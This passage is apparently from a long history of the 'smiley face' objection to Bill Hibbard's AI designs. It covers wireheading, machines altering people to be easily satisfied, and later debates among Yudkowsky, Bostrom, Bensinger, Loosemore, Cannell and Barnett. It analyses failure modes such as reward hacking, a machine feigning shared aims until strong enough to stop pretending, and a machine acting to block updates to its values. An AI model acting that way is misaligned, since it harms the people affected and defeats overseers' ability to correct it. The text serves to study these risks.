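One of Hibbard's two worked examples shows why such a machine would not use the delusion box. A switch takes a random position every four steps and otherwise stays where it is. The machine can observe the switch directly, and it scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next position. If it watches the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the fourth, so it averages $0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.875$. If it feeds itself false readings, it can only guess, and it averages 0.5. Self-deception lowers its utility because it needs accurate information to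 predict the switch.

Hibbard acknowledged that two examples do not prove anything about machines in general. The argument also requires a world with some randomness, because in a perfectly predictable world, a machine that had learned the rules would lose nothing if it stopped observing.

More importantly, this design does nothing to stop the machine from altering people. Suppose the machine has a third plan for the lonely woman, which is to play pictures of her beaming into its own cameras. A machine that maximises its reward signal would accept this plan. A model-based machine would not, because its model still rates her satisfaction at 4. But the altered woman really is satisfied, so an accurate model rates her satisfaction at 10, and a machine that computes utility from that rating will alter her. Hibbard later called the corruption of people "another form of the wireheading" (a machine's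 seizing control of its own reward), but the two failures are less alike than this suggests, because a machine that fools its own cameras has a false picture of the world, while one that alters people has a true picture.

The remedy for self-deception is also incomplete. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues that some utility functions defined on a model's states directly favour self-delusion. It adds that a machine still learning what to value can delude itself less directly, by shifting the evidence towards utility functions that are easier to satisfy. Hibbard objected in private that his functions differed in spirit from the paper's, but the paper replies that a similar argument seems to apply to both.

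Dewey's remedy may leave this route open. As the post *Value learners & wireheading* explains, his machine considers several possible utility functions and scores each future by the ones that would seem probable if that future came about. It may therefore gain by bringing about a future in which the evidence favours a utility function that is easy to satisfy. Hibbard's next design instead scores every future by the values people hold now.

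### The exchange with Luke Muehlhauser

From April to July 2012, Hibbard discussed the subject in writing with Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute. Hibbard thought the institute was too pessimistic about whether machines could learn human values. He argued that people learn what their friends value by being close to them for a long time, and that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to do the same. Muehlhauser agreed that such a machine could learn human values but, like Yudkowsky before him, denied that this would motivate it to act on them. Hibbard admitted that he had no proof of a technical solution. He was more afraid of a machine that knew the values of its rich and powerful owners perfectly well and served nobody else.

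Hibbard mainly argued that people's values are inconsistent and can't be combined perfectly, but that every reasonable person ranks human extinction at the bottom, so any of a range of sensible methods for combining values should produce a machine that avoids it. Muehlhauser replied that most people think some fates are worse than death, that many people would prefer an extinction without much suffering to the way things are now, and that someone would still have to define "human". Hibbard changed "the bottom" to nearly the bottom and kept the rest of his argument.

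His argument is fairly strong for extinction, because the agreement is so wide. It hardly applies to altering people, since they would still be alive. Near the end of the exchange, Muehlhauser listed other futures that people would hate, including one in which machines adjust everyone's dopamine and leave them lying on the ground attached to drips. Hibbard did not address this before the exchange closed on 7 July. Two months later he published his note about the modification of humans. He thanked Muehlhauser for "helpful discussions" in the paper that set out his new design, but it is unclear whether the exchange changed his mind on this point.

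### A machine that learns before it acts

Hibbard (2012) presented the new design in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) recalled that it won a Singularity Institute prize for the best safety paper at the 2012 conference on artificial general intelligence, and added that people had since largely forgotten the paper.

The paper starts from a circular problem. A machine needs great learning ability to learn human values, but a machine with that ability is safe only if it already has those values. Writing the values down would solve this problem, but Hibbard did not think people could do it. In the book he cited an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers sometimes handed them the photograph they had rejected, and many of the men happily explained why they had preferred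 it. He compared written values to the grammar rules that linguists once wrote for translation programs, which did worse than programs that learned from large amounts of real text.

His solution is an agent in two stages. The first stage only learns a model of the world, using the formula for $\lambda$ above, and does not plan or act. To learn how people respond to machines, it watches a large number of separate "surrogate" machines talk to people. Each surrogate talks to only one person, so none of them can build up a model of society.

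Hibbard proved that the first stage will report its model honestly. The history it has to explain is already over when it starts computing, so nothing in its report can change its score. The proof seems sound for the program he defined, but the paper requires the surrogates to be safe and about as intelligent as people, so the design assumes someone has already solved a smaller version of the problem.

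The second stage acts in the world. It needs a utility function, and it gets one by interviewing the people in the model. Hibbard first considered asking each modelled person, in each possible future, how she rates her recent experience. He saw that this would give the machine a motive to alter her, for the reason he gave in his note. So he had the machine put the question to the person as she is at the start. For a person $d$, the present state of the model $z_0$ and a possible future $z'$, the rating is

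$$u_d(z_0)\big(h_d(z')\big) = \frac{\sum_{z''} P(z'' \mid z_0)\, w(z'')}{\sum_{z''} P(z'' \mid z_0)}$$

Here $h_d(z')$ is what happens to $d$ in that future. Each $z''$ is one way the interview might go, $P(z'' \mid z_0)$ is its probability, and $w(z'')$ is the rating between 0 and 1 that she gives at the end. The formula averages her ratings over the interviews that finish in a reasonable time.

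The machine is not certain which $z_0$ is the true present. It therefore averages the ratings over all the present states that fit the history so far, $h_0$, and writes the result $u_d(h_0)$. Then it combines everyone:

$$u_0(h', z') = \frac{1}{|D_0|} \sum_{d \in D_0} f\Big(u_d(h_0)\big(h_d(z')\big)\Big)$$

The set $D_0$ is the designers' list of the people alive when the second stage starts, and $|D_0|$ is their number. The history $h'$ is what the machine would do and observe on the way to that future. The function $f$ always rises, but more slowly at higher values, so the machine gains most by helping the least satisfied. If $f$ is the square root, for example, lifting someone from 0.04 to 0.16 adds 0.2 to the sum, while the same lift from 0.64 to 0.76 adds about 0.07. The model-based formula averages $u_0$ over the possible $z'$ to give the utility that the machine maximises.

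Hibbard considered replacing the average with the rating of the least satisfied person, which would be closer to the principle he had taken from Rawls in 2005. He decided against it, partly because one dead or inconsolable person could then leave the machine with no way to improve its score.

The table compares the three plans for the lonely woman, still on a scale of 10. Each design picks the plan with the highest number in its column.

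| Plan | What the machine's cameras report | Her real satisfaction afterwards | Her rating of that future today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better work and more company | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Alter her brain | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Play false pictures into the cameras | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| **Design that uses the column** | Designs of 2001, 2004 and 2008 | Model-based utility, aimed at satisfaction | Two-stage agent |
| **Plan it picks** | Either the alteration or the false pictures, whichever is easier | The alteration | Better work and more company |

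### What the interview can reveal

Everything in the last column depends on the woman rating the altered future at 1, so she has to find out what is wrong with it. Hibbard's method for this is ingenious and fits his career in visualisation: the machine runs two copies of its model, one in the present and one in the future, and connects them. The modelled woman of today explores the future world as an interactive scene and then rates it.

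But she sees only a short interval at the end of that future. She might meet a cheerful older version of herself with a dull job and no visitors, and conclude that she had learned to enjoy being alone. The machine compares many futures and picks the highest rated, so it favours futures that look good on a short visit. Hibbard conceded that the modelled person is visualising a life instead of living it, and that he could not prove that the second stage avoids all unintended behaviour. He argued that the second stage would at least avoid anything that a large majority of people abhor. That seems reasonable for a catastrophe that anybody would notice, but less so for an alteration that leaves everyone smiling. The experiment with the photographs does not support his argument, since it suggests that people will readily justify whatever they are shown.

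In 2019 Hibbard compared his design with *Human Compatible*, a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who suggested that people might judge possible future lives by watching films of them. Hibbard agreed with Russell that nobody should use AI to engineer human preferences. But he called it "an interesting question" how present people would value futures in which their values had changed, and the protection against the error he had admitted depends on the answer.

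### Keeping the values up to date

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* combines these papers into one account. Its title page lists Hibbard's affiliations as his old department and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the former Singularity Institute. The book gives the utility function three arguments, $u(h_m, h_x, h')$. The machine learns its model from the history $h_m$, and the people living at the end of $h_x$ judge the future $h'$. Setting $h_x = h'$ lets future people judge their own lives, which gives the machine an incentive to alter those people. Hibbard instead sets $h_x = h_m$, so that present people judge the future.

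The values of present people will eventually be out of date. Hibbard asked whether anyone would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries, and concluded that the machine must relearn people's values periodically, perhaps at every step. Yudkowsky's objection of December 2002, that a machine will protect its current goals from change, applies to this design too. Hibbard himself had since proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* that, under some usual assumptions, a machine that modifies itself only for a definite gain will never change its utility function. In the book he warned that a machine might therefore act to eliminate the updates to its values.

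His first remedy was to write the updates into the machine's definition, so that it never has to choose them. This keeps the machine from choosing against the updates, but a capable machine could still interfere with the equipment that carries them out. Hibbard thought a further design, in which the machine also models itself, dealt with this better.

Updating also allows gradual change. Suppose the machine alters the woman slightly every year, and each year she rates the next small change at 7.1 and staying as she is at 7. After thirty years she might have become the person whose life she would once have rated 1. A short-sighted machine would approve every step, but one that looked thirty years ahead would take that rating of 1 into account and avoid the path. Hibbard wanted a discount $\gamma$ close to 1, which makes distant years count.

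Hibbard called the design "collectivist and intrusive" and said it did not match his somewhat libertarian instincts. No machine could compute its equations exactly with the resources available in this universe, so a real one would have to approximate them.

### Whether the smiley-face objection is moot

Hibbard could fairly call the argument moot if he meant only that he no longer defended the 2001 design, but his admission does not answer the objection. The smiley faces are a problem if the recogniser is wrong about what counts as a happy person, whereas the alteration of people is a problem even if the recogniser is right. The 2001 design had both faults. Others also kept using the example. In the post *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering*, MIRI (2014) objected to the idea of training a machine to promote whatever goes with camera images of smiling humans.

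*Model-based Utility Functions* raises almost the same classification question. The designers cannot know in advance how the machine's model will be structured, so they have to describe what they care about and rely on the machine to find it in the model. In Hibbard's example, utility is 1 when "John Smith is healthy". The machine must work out which part of its model is John Smith and which part is his health. Hibbard wrote that the description might match nothing, and in one of his toy examples he noted that it might also match several things. He assumed that algorithms for the matching would exist and did not discuss them. If the description were "people are happy", the machine might match it to a smiley face at this step.

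The two-stage agent handles the smiley face objection much better. The designers list the people whose ratings count, and molecular smiley faces aren't on the list. The machine asks a modelled person for a numerical rating, so it doesn't need to find happiness in its model either. A modelled person who toured a galaxy of smiley faces would presumably rate it close to 0. This is a far better reply than the one Hibbard gave in 2006, when he assumed that a clever machine would respect what people thought of the smiley faces, because the machine's reward now depends on what they would think. The protection may weaken over time, since he suggested that the people on the list could decide by consensus which new beings to add, much as in the two-process design.

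The remaining question is whether the model predicts people correctly. It learns from their past behaviour, and nobody has ever rated a world full of molecular factories or one in which a machine has rewritten their wishes. Two models can fit the entire history and still predict different ratings for those worlds, just as Yudkowsky's two labellings agreed on the training examples. In the 2012 paper, each model is a program, and a program of length $|q|$ bits starts with a weight of $4^{-|q|}$. If two programs explain the history equally well and one is two bits shorter, it gets sixteen times the weight of the other, and the formula for $\lambda$ then discards the longer one. If the longer program was the one that predicted people would mind being altered, the machine will alter them. Hibbard claimed in 2019 that his design follows Russell's advice to leave some probability on every logically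 possible preference. This is doubtful, because the machine keeps a single program and so retains only the uncertainty within that program.

In a companion paper, *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, Hibbard proposed that designers simulate a machine before building it and explore the futures that it predicts will fulfil its motives. The simulation is meant to show what the machine would aim for, so it need not be an accurate forecast. Designers who found a galaxy of smiley faces would not build the machine, but they could more easily miss the problem with a city of contented people unless they checked how those people had come to be so easily pleased.

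## Would a machine that understood happiness pursue it? The dispute from 2011 to 2026

By the end of their 2008 exchange, Legg and Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could know what people mean by happiness and still pursue something else. Most later writers accepted this and argued over whether anyone would build such a machine. Once language models could talk sensibly about happiness, they also argued over what Yudkowsky had originally claimed.

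### A utility function of smiles

Yudkowsky restated his objection in *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, a paper for the 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence. He quotes Hibbard's sentences about building the recogniser and wiring it in, then recalls warning Hibbard about superintelligences with a utility function of "smiles". The design he recalls differs from the one he quotes, with smiles as the only thing the machine values instead of one sign of happiness among several, and a utility function in place of the reward.

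The first change makes the proposal look sillier than it was, because a fixed grin would score perfectly under a rule that counts smiles. The second does little harm, because a capable planner maximising its predicted reward would search for high-scoring outcomes in much the same way.

A more charitable reading is that "smiles" describes what Yudkowsky expected the recogniser to learn, whatever its makers called it. He imagines a machine with a video camera that learns a category from examples. A smiling man and a smiling woman belong to it, and a cat, a frowning woman and a mountain do not. An unwary designer would call the category "happiness", but Yudkowsky recommends a meaningless label such as G0034. He took this advice from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that AI researchers fooled themselves with the names they gave parts of their programs. The rest restates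 the argument of *Magical Categories* more neatly, still using a machine that only looks at pictures.

Yudkowsky added that, as far as he knew, Hibbard had not abandoned his proposal. Hibbard did defend the general idea until September 2012. But the remark was misleading about the passage Yudkowsky had just quoted, because Hibbard had repudiated hard-wired recognition in a June 2006 message to Yudkowsky.

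Both men thought a machine should learn human values instead of following a list, and the abstract of the shorter published version recommends learning them in detail. They disagreed about how hard this would be. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, Hibbard called a passage that relied on the 2011 paper "overly pessimistic about machines learning human values". The passage, which Muehlhauser had written with a colleague, said that specifying what people value might be extraordinarily difficult, and that letting a machine learn good goals from reward and punishment might be no easier. It did not claim that a superintelligence would fail to understand people, a distinction that became important ten years later.

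### Bostrom's paralysed faces

The best-known later version of the example is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He used it to illustrate "perverse instantiation", in which a machine satisfies a goal as stated but violates the intentions of the people who stated it. If the goal is to make people smile, the machine paralyses their facial muscles into constant beaming smiles. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with the muscles directly, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they instead ask it to make people happy, it implants electrodes in their pleasure centres.

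The faces in Bostrom's example are human and smiling, so his machine classifies them correctly. That makes the example closer to the wired faces at the end of Yudkowsky's 2008 essay than to the molecular smiley faces. His sequence also shows why adding exceptions is a poor remedy, since each exception rules out one method and leaves the next easiest one available.

Bostrom anticipated the objection that a machine able to interpret "make us smile" would know enough about how people use words to know that the speaker did not want paralysis. He answered that the English sentence stands for whatever the programmers wrote in code, and the machine's final goal is what that code represents. The machine may understand what the programmers meant, but it would use that understanding only as a means to its final goal. For example, it might find out what they meant so that it could pretend to share their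 aims until it was strong enough to stop pretending.

### The genie that knows

Rob Bensinger, who worked for MIRI, had already made this reply in a September 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, whose title became a slogan. He was answering Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher who had argued that a machine too confused to distinguish human pleasure from a dopamine drip would also be too confused to know which end of a weapon to point at its enemy, and so would be no threat to anyone. Hibbard had also argued, in 2006, that the smiley faces objection contradicted itself in this way.

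Bensinger imagines a man who asks a superintelligent genie to fulfil his values and finds himself in a heap of ashes. The man considers whether the genie was too stupid to understand him, too weak to do what he asked, or hostile. None of these explanations fits a superintelligence that nobody designed to hate people, so he concludes that the disaster cannot have happened. He overlooks the possibility that the genie understood him but had no goal that depended on what he meant.

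The natural response is to give the machine that goal, by programming it to do what people mean and then telling it to be good. Bensinger's main objection is that programmers would have to specify the goal before they had a superintelligence that could understand it. They would start by writing a "seed", a much simpler program that improves itself until it becomes a superintelligence. The seed may not be able to understand an instruction to follow the true meaning of instructions, so the programmers have to express that instruction in terms the seed can already use. If they get it slightly wrong, the seed will grow into a superintelligence that can recognize the error and explain how they should have written the seed, but has no reason to correct itself.

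He also doubted that programming a machine to do what people mean would be easier than programming it to satisfy their preferences. Interpreting a request often requires knowing what the speaker values. Someone who asks for a quiet evening does not want the neighbours killed, but a machine could not learn this from the definitions of the words. A program that reliably interpreted such requests would already contain much of the description of human values that the programmers were trying to avoid writing.

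Loosemore had assumed that a machine confused about goals would be confused about weapons too. Bensinger's essay answers this well by pointing out that it is much easier to set up situations that reward a machine for reasoning better than situations that reward better answers to moral questions. The first is fairly easy because bad reasoning leads to visible failures, as when a bridge built on bad physics falls down. A machine would soon discover that it was holding a gun the wrong way round, but if it valued the wrong thing, getting that thing would not show it that anything was wrong.

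In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky adapted his 2003 warning about the mannequins to a machine that people reward by pressing a button. As the machine approaches human intelligence, it has a reason to claim that the training has made it moral. Once it is far more intelligent than people, it turns all available matter into reward-button circuitry.

Bensinger's argument depends heavily on the seed, a simple program in which people install a goal. He pictures this program becoming superintelligent more or less by itself, and gaining understanding only when it is too late for anyone to change the goal. The timing objection would be much weaker if machines could understand people well while people could still alter and retrain them. One later commenter on the slogan complained that it relied on the assumption of a hand-written utility function, which language models do not have, and thought "doesn't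 care" should be "might not care".

### Loosemore's nanny

Loosemore replied at length in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). The nanny is a superintelligence with the goal of making people happy. It decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip and ignores their protests. Loosemore also discussed Yudkowsky's smiley faces, and thought all these stories relied on the same incoherent kind of machine, so there was no point in arguing about them one at a time.

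Loosemore argued that a superintelligence would know that its programmers make mistakes, that its own machinery can go wrong, and that happiness has no sharp definition and is a concept people apply by weighing many considerations at once. If it concluded that the way to make people happy was to force them onto a drip while they begged it to stop, that conclusion would contradict almost everything else it knew about happiness. Any sensible system, he argued, would treat so large a contradiction as evidence of a fault and stop to check. The nanny instead acts as though its reasoning could never be wrong, an assumption Loosemore called the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".

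He then argued that such a machine would never become dangerous. If it trusted absurd conclusions about happiness, it would also trust absurd conclusions about engineering and its own program. It would fail constantly during development, and its builders would repair it or throw it away.

Loosemore wanted designers to build a different kind of mind, which he called swarm relaxation intelligence. Such a system settles on an answer by satisfying as many weak constraints as it can, so one bad rule could not determine the result by itself. Suppose a thousand pieces of knowledge bear on whether a plan makes people happy. One is that dopamine produces pleasure, and hundreds of others concern freedom, friendship and what people say they want. The dopamine drip satisfies the first but violates most of the rest, so the system rejects it.

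*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reply to Loosemore, denies that Yudkowsky's machine needs the doctrine. In this account of Yudkowsky's view, the machine listens to the protests, understands them, updates its beliefs and realises that its programmers now regard the goal they gave it as a mistake. It still acts as before, because nobody programmed it to do what its programmers wanted.

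The reply is right about the machine Yudkowsky described. The nanny would be irrational if it believed that the drip was what people meant by happiness, but it only has to believe, correctly, that the drip scores highest on the measure it maximises. Loosemore's weak constraints face a similar difficulty. A machine's knowledge that people hate the drip counts against the plan only if the machine is designed that way, and it could instead use that knowledge to plan for their resistance. Loosemore insisted that his argument was about a machine that knows its goals are rigidly written, not about rigidity itself. He thought such a machine would have to treat its own goals as a likely malfunction, but "malfunction" here means a departure from what the builders intended, and the machine may not share that standard.

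### Where the two sides part

Bensinger and Loosemore were describing different machines. Let $M_t$ be what a machine knows about the world at time $t$, and let $x$ be an outcome of its action $a$. Let $U_0$ be a scoring rule that the builders fixed at the start. Let $W(x; M_t)$ be the machine's current estimate of how well an outcome matches what the builders meant. Two designs are then possible:

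$$a_{\text{fixed}} = \arg\max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}_{M_t}\big[\,U_0(x) \mid a\,\big], \qquad a_{\text{meant}} = \arg\max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}_{M_t}\big[\,W(x; M_t) \mid a\,\big]$$

Suppose $U_0$ measures pleasure and gives the drip 10 and ordinary help 7. Both machines also estimate correctly that their builders would give the drip 1 and ordinary help 8. The first design chooses the drip and the second chooses ordinary help, although both machines have all four numbers. More knowledge helps both machines predict outcomes, but it improves the scoring rule only in the second.

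Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Bensinger assumed the first design, in which the builders set the machine's goal before it understands happiness, or separately from that understanding. Loosemore assumed that a well-built mind would be closer to the second, in which the machine's understanding of happiness helps determine what it pursues. Intelligence alone produces neither design. Human minds are only weak evidence for Loosemore's view. Nobody can cleanly divide a person into a part that knows and a part that wants, but engineers sometimes design things more neatly than evolution does.

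Hibbard's 2001 design is of the first kind, with the hard-wired recogniser as $U_0$. So if Loosemore is right about good engineering, he has condemned the original proposal rather than defended it. But his prediction that such a machine would fail early does not follow, because helping people in ordinary ways may be its best plan under either rule while it is weak.

Loosemore's prediction is more plausible if the machine's beliefs and goals both come from one learned system. A gross error about happiness would then tend to show up in what the machine says as well as in what it does, so its builders could notice it. By 2022 the most capable systems worked roughly this way.

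### Cannell and the charge of caricature

In August 2022, Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* listed what she saw as holes in the usual argument that superhuman AI would destroy humanity. One was that a machine might learn human values without leaving out anything vital, much as image generators learn to produce convincing faces without being given a list of the parts, even though a missing nose would ruin a face.

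Nate Soares of MIRI objected that searching for whatever most strongly triggers a face detector does not produce a human face. Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher who took part in the discussion of Grace's essay, answered that image generators do not work like this. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until it has a picture typical of those it trained on. It does not search for the most face-like picture possible. This is correct, and it means that the generators are good evidence that a network can learn what faces look like. They are weaker evidence about Hibbard's machine, which does search for the highest score. Another participant said that withstanding optimisation is a far harder test for a model than capturing typical cases.

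Cannell also thought that Yudkowsky had caricatured Hibbard. Hibbard had proposed that the machine learn what happiness is from several kinds of evidence, and Yudkowsky had answered as though it would learn to value smiles. A defender of Yudkowsky replied that this made no difference. He wrote that he had been explaining to people for a decade that the machine would know what they cared about but would not care about it.

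Cannell usefully distinguished two meanings of "learning human values". In one, people train a recogniser before the machine reaches human intelligence, then use it as the machine's goal. In the other, a superintelligence with some unrelated goal learns about human values because it learns about everything. The slogan about the genie is a reply to people who think the second kind of learning makes a machine safe. Hibbard had proposed the first kind, in which the recogniser's learned concept of happiness is the goal. If the recogniser learned happiness well, the machine would pursue happiness, with no separate step at which it could fail to care.

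His opponent had a good reply, which was that people would have to label which recordings show someone happy, and people make mistakes. Suppose they watch 10,000 clips for fifteen seconds each, and in 300 of them a miserable person fools everyone by acting cheerful. If the raters get the other clips right, a recogniser that detected real happiness would disagree with the labels 300 times, while one that detected whatever looks happy to a rater in fifteen seconds would never disagree, so training would favour the second. A powerful machine with that recogniser would fill the universe with things that look happy for fifteen seconds. This argument for an outcome like the smiley faces is more convincing than Yudkowsky's, because it holds even if the recogniser is highly intelligent and the examples are plentiful.

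The two then disagreed about how to use a recogniser. The defender thought that nobody knew how to turn a classifier of video frames into a goal for a planning machine. Cannell thought this was straightforward, because a classifier is just a coarser utility function that sorts its input into a few classes instead of giving it a number. He would have applied the classifier to predicted states of the world rather than to video. He is right that the conversion is easy to write down, but the resulting number might not track happiness once a powerful machine has maximised it. Cannell set that question aside as long-term robustness.

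Cannell said he did not expect Hibbard's plan as a whole to work. He thought a machine with a crude measure of happiness was more likely to fill the universe with people bred for docility, stupidity and bliss than with smiling faces. This is close to the error Hibbard admitted in 2012. Cannell wanted machines to increase people's power to choose among future options instead, reasoning that almost any goal is easier to reach with more options. But he thought deep learning had changed the outlook since 2011, because a network might now learn a reasonable proxy for what people want even if nobody could write it down.

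### Language models as judges

Two longer essays in 2023 developed this claim. Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, published *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that March in response to a podcast interview. One of his objections applies to Yudkowsky's 2008 counting argument. Pope thought that, although a vast number of minds may be possible, only a small range of learning processes could produce a capable one in practice, and those processes learn from data that people have made. The number of possible minds is therefore a poor guide to what engineers will get. This is a fair reply to the counting argument, which Yudkowsky already needed other arguments to support, but it does not show that the minds in the smaller range have good goals.

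Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* dealt more directly with what Yudkowsky and MIRI had claimed. Barnett revisited the problem of telling a machine which outcomes are good. He pointed out that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person could. Developers could query it whenever they liked, so they had something close to a working description of human values that another machine might use. He argued that if people at MIRI had expected such a description to be very hard to obtain, they should now be somewhat more optimistic.

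The example that best suits his argument comes from Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. It describes an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a condition set by its user comes true. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be far from it, and an explosion throws her body clear. In another version, the device avoids any future in which the user presses an Emergency Regret Button, and a burning beam falls on him before he can reach it. The user could keep adding conditions like this without ever describing what he wants. But a language model asked about either outcome would immediately answer that it was not what he had in mind.

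Yudkowsky and Bensinger both rejected Barnett's account. Yudkowsky distinguished between getting a concept into a machine's predictions and getting it into its preferences, and maintained that MIRI had always been concerned with the second. Bensinger had drawn a similar distinction in the title of an essay ten years earlier. Yudkowsky had never doubted that a capable machine could predict what people would call good, as GPT-4 could. He later added a note at the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying that the essay was about the complexity of what people need a machine to want, and did not claim that a superintelligence could not understand it.

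This reply disputes a claim that Barnett had been careful not to make. He accepted that Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to understand human values. He argued that a model people can consult and copy today is different from an understanding that exists only inside a superintelligence they cannot control, because the model can serve as part of a specification. Cannell had drawn the same distinction the year before, and the genie slogan is no better as a reply to Barnett than it was to Cannell.

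### What the 2006 and 2008 texts claimed

The messages that Hibbard kept from June 2006 support Yudkowsky's reply in one respect, since they show that it is a misreading to say he expected a stupid superintelligence. Yudkowsky wrote then that a superintelligence could tell smiley faces from human smiles without being bound to classify them as people would wish. He repeated this to Legg in 2008, adding that the machine would learn what people believe is right.

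But *Magical Categories* also contains a passage that is hard to reconcile with the reply. Yudkowsky describes a novice who thinks the difficulty is forcing a machine to do what people want when it would prefer something else. He answers that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication". The designer has to convey the boundaries of categories such as "good", and no data available early in the machine's development can fully define them.

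Zack M. Davis, a writer on the same forums, quoted this passage in the 2022 discussion. He argued that if the problem is communication, then the machine fails to care because it never learned what to care about. Successfully teaching "goodness" from data would then be important news, even if humanity might still die for other reasons. Cannell's opponent conceded that these were better quotations than Cannell's, and that Yudkowsky's emphasis might have shifted between 2008 and 2013. He suggested that Yudkowsky's point concerned the period when people can still shape a machine's goals, and that by the time the machine fully understood "goodness", it would be too late to give it that goal. He did not think the models of 2022 were close to understanding it, since people themselves cannot say what they would value after long reflection.

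Davis also quoted a passage in which Yudkowsky mocked the idea of showing a neural network winning and losing sequences of chess moves and expecting it to produce winning ones. Davis thought this had aged badly, since DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. His opponent objected that such programs also search through possible continuations. Another participant then quoted results for AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier program for the board game Go. One of its networks, without any search, had won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, a Go program of good amateur strength.

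So the comparison was a poor choice, but it weakens the argument about happiness less than Davis's quotation suggests. The rules of chess define exactly who has won, so a network that learns a false idea of winning loses games, and the losses correct it. There is no such rule for happiness, so a recogniser with a false idea of it can go on scoring well.

The table separates the claims that people ran together in this dispute.

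| Claim | Did Yudkowsky make it in 2006 or 2008? | Does it matter that a model can learn what people mean by happiness? |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence would be unable to understand what people meant | No, he denied it in both years | It confirms what he expected |
| Labels given to a young machine would teach it the wrong category | Yes, in both years | Yes, it weakens the claim, at least for ordinary cases |
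| A machine with the wrong goal would keep it after learning what people meant | Yes, in both years | No, unless someone connects the goal to what the machine has learned |
| A machine that learned the category "smile" perfectly would still do terrible things to produce smiles | Yes, in 2008 | Only if the designers reward something better than smiles |

Yudkowsky's reply to Barnett is accurate about the third claim but leaves out the second, which is about learning and is the one the smiley faces illustrate. Hibbard disputed that second claim on 5 June 2006, when he protested that a good recogniser would not be fooled, and he now looks right about smiley faces. Language models can easily tell a drawing of a smile from a happy person, and people can consult them before any machine is able to fill a galaxy with smiley faces. This counts against Yudkowsky's expectation in 2008 that labels and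 definitions could not convey such a category in time. It does not show that the models classify every case correctly, and a maximising machine would search for the cases they get wrong.

This supports Hibbard less than Cannell suggested. The 2001 column had proposed that simple machines learn the category from faces and voices. Instead, large ones learned it from an enormous amount of human writing, which is much closer to what Legg had in mind when he wrote of soap operas and political debates. Legg's approach also requires engineers to make the concept the machine's goal after the machine has learned it, and the two sides still dispute that step.

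### A different reason to expect the wrong goal

Davis returned to the subject in two 2024 essays that link to *Magical Categories*. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, published in February, is a dialogue between an optimist called Simplicia and a pessimist called Doomimir. Simplicia takes the helpfulness of trained language models as evidence that people can teach machines what they want. Doomimir replies that a system can play a helpful character without being one, as a sober actor can play a drunk. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, published in April, considers pictures altered so slightly that people see no difference, but a network mislabels them. Such pictures suggest that a learned category can be right in every case its makers think to test and still be wrong in nearly identical ones. The second essay is more relevant to Hibbard's proposal, because his machine acts on the recogniser's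 output whether or not any character lies behind it.

People were still citing the 2008 essay in comments under Barnett's post in January 2025. That September, Yudkowsky and Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which relies mainly on a different argument. They argue that engineers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI until it behaves as they want, without writing its goals or even a rule for scoring outcomes, so the drives it ends up with need not match what they rewarded. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who sought out sugary, energy-rich food. Their descendants like sweetness itself, and have invented sweeteners that contain no energy.

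One of the book's illustrations closely resembles the objections of 2003. It describes an AI that a company has trained to delight its users. In the version where training works most nearly as intended, the AI keeps people drugged and confined so that they go on expressing delight. In a version with one small complication, it prefers artificial conversation partners, which are easier to delight than people. The two outcomes match the happiness drug and the mannequins that Yudkowsky had described in response to Hibbard's draft law, though the book's example is a chatbot.

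The cause has changed, though. In the 2006 argument, the machine pursued what its recogniser rewarded, and the recogniser was wrong. In the 2025 argument, the machine might acquire some other aim from its training even if the reward were perfect. Pointing out how well language models understand happiness is therefore a much weaker reply to the newer argument, which does not depend on their misunderstanding it. Evidence for the newer argument is also not evidence for the older one, because a system that ignored a sound recogniser and pursued its own aim would be dangerous even though no recogniser had mistaken smiley faces for happy people.

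## What trained systems have shown about the two halves of the proposal

Since 2006, engineers have built rough versions of both halves of Hibbard's machine. Programs read emotion from faces, voices and posture, and companies train chatbots partly on whether people liked the answers. No such system has anything like the power Hibbard and Yudkowsky had in mind, but researchers can now test each half separately.

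The results concern different failures. A recogniser may misclassify something new, and a machine may score well on a proxy without achieving the intended goal, or alter people until they are easier to satisfy.

### How much a face reveals

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and her colleagues, concluded that people smile when they are happy more often than chance would predict. But people also show happiness in other ways and smile for other reasons, so the reviewers thought nobody could confidently infer happiness from a smile alone.

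Happiness is one of the easier emotions to read from a face. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Their faces varied a great deal, and only fear, happiness and surprise, out of 13 kinds of emotion, had a moderately reliable expression. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* is more encouraging for Hibbard's proposal, because it compares faces with what people said they felt. It covers 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos, mostly from North America, Europe and Japan. Facial movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of the reported feelings, although individuals differed enormously.

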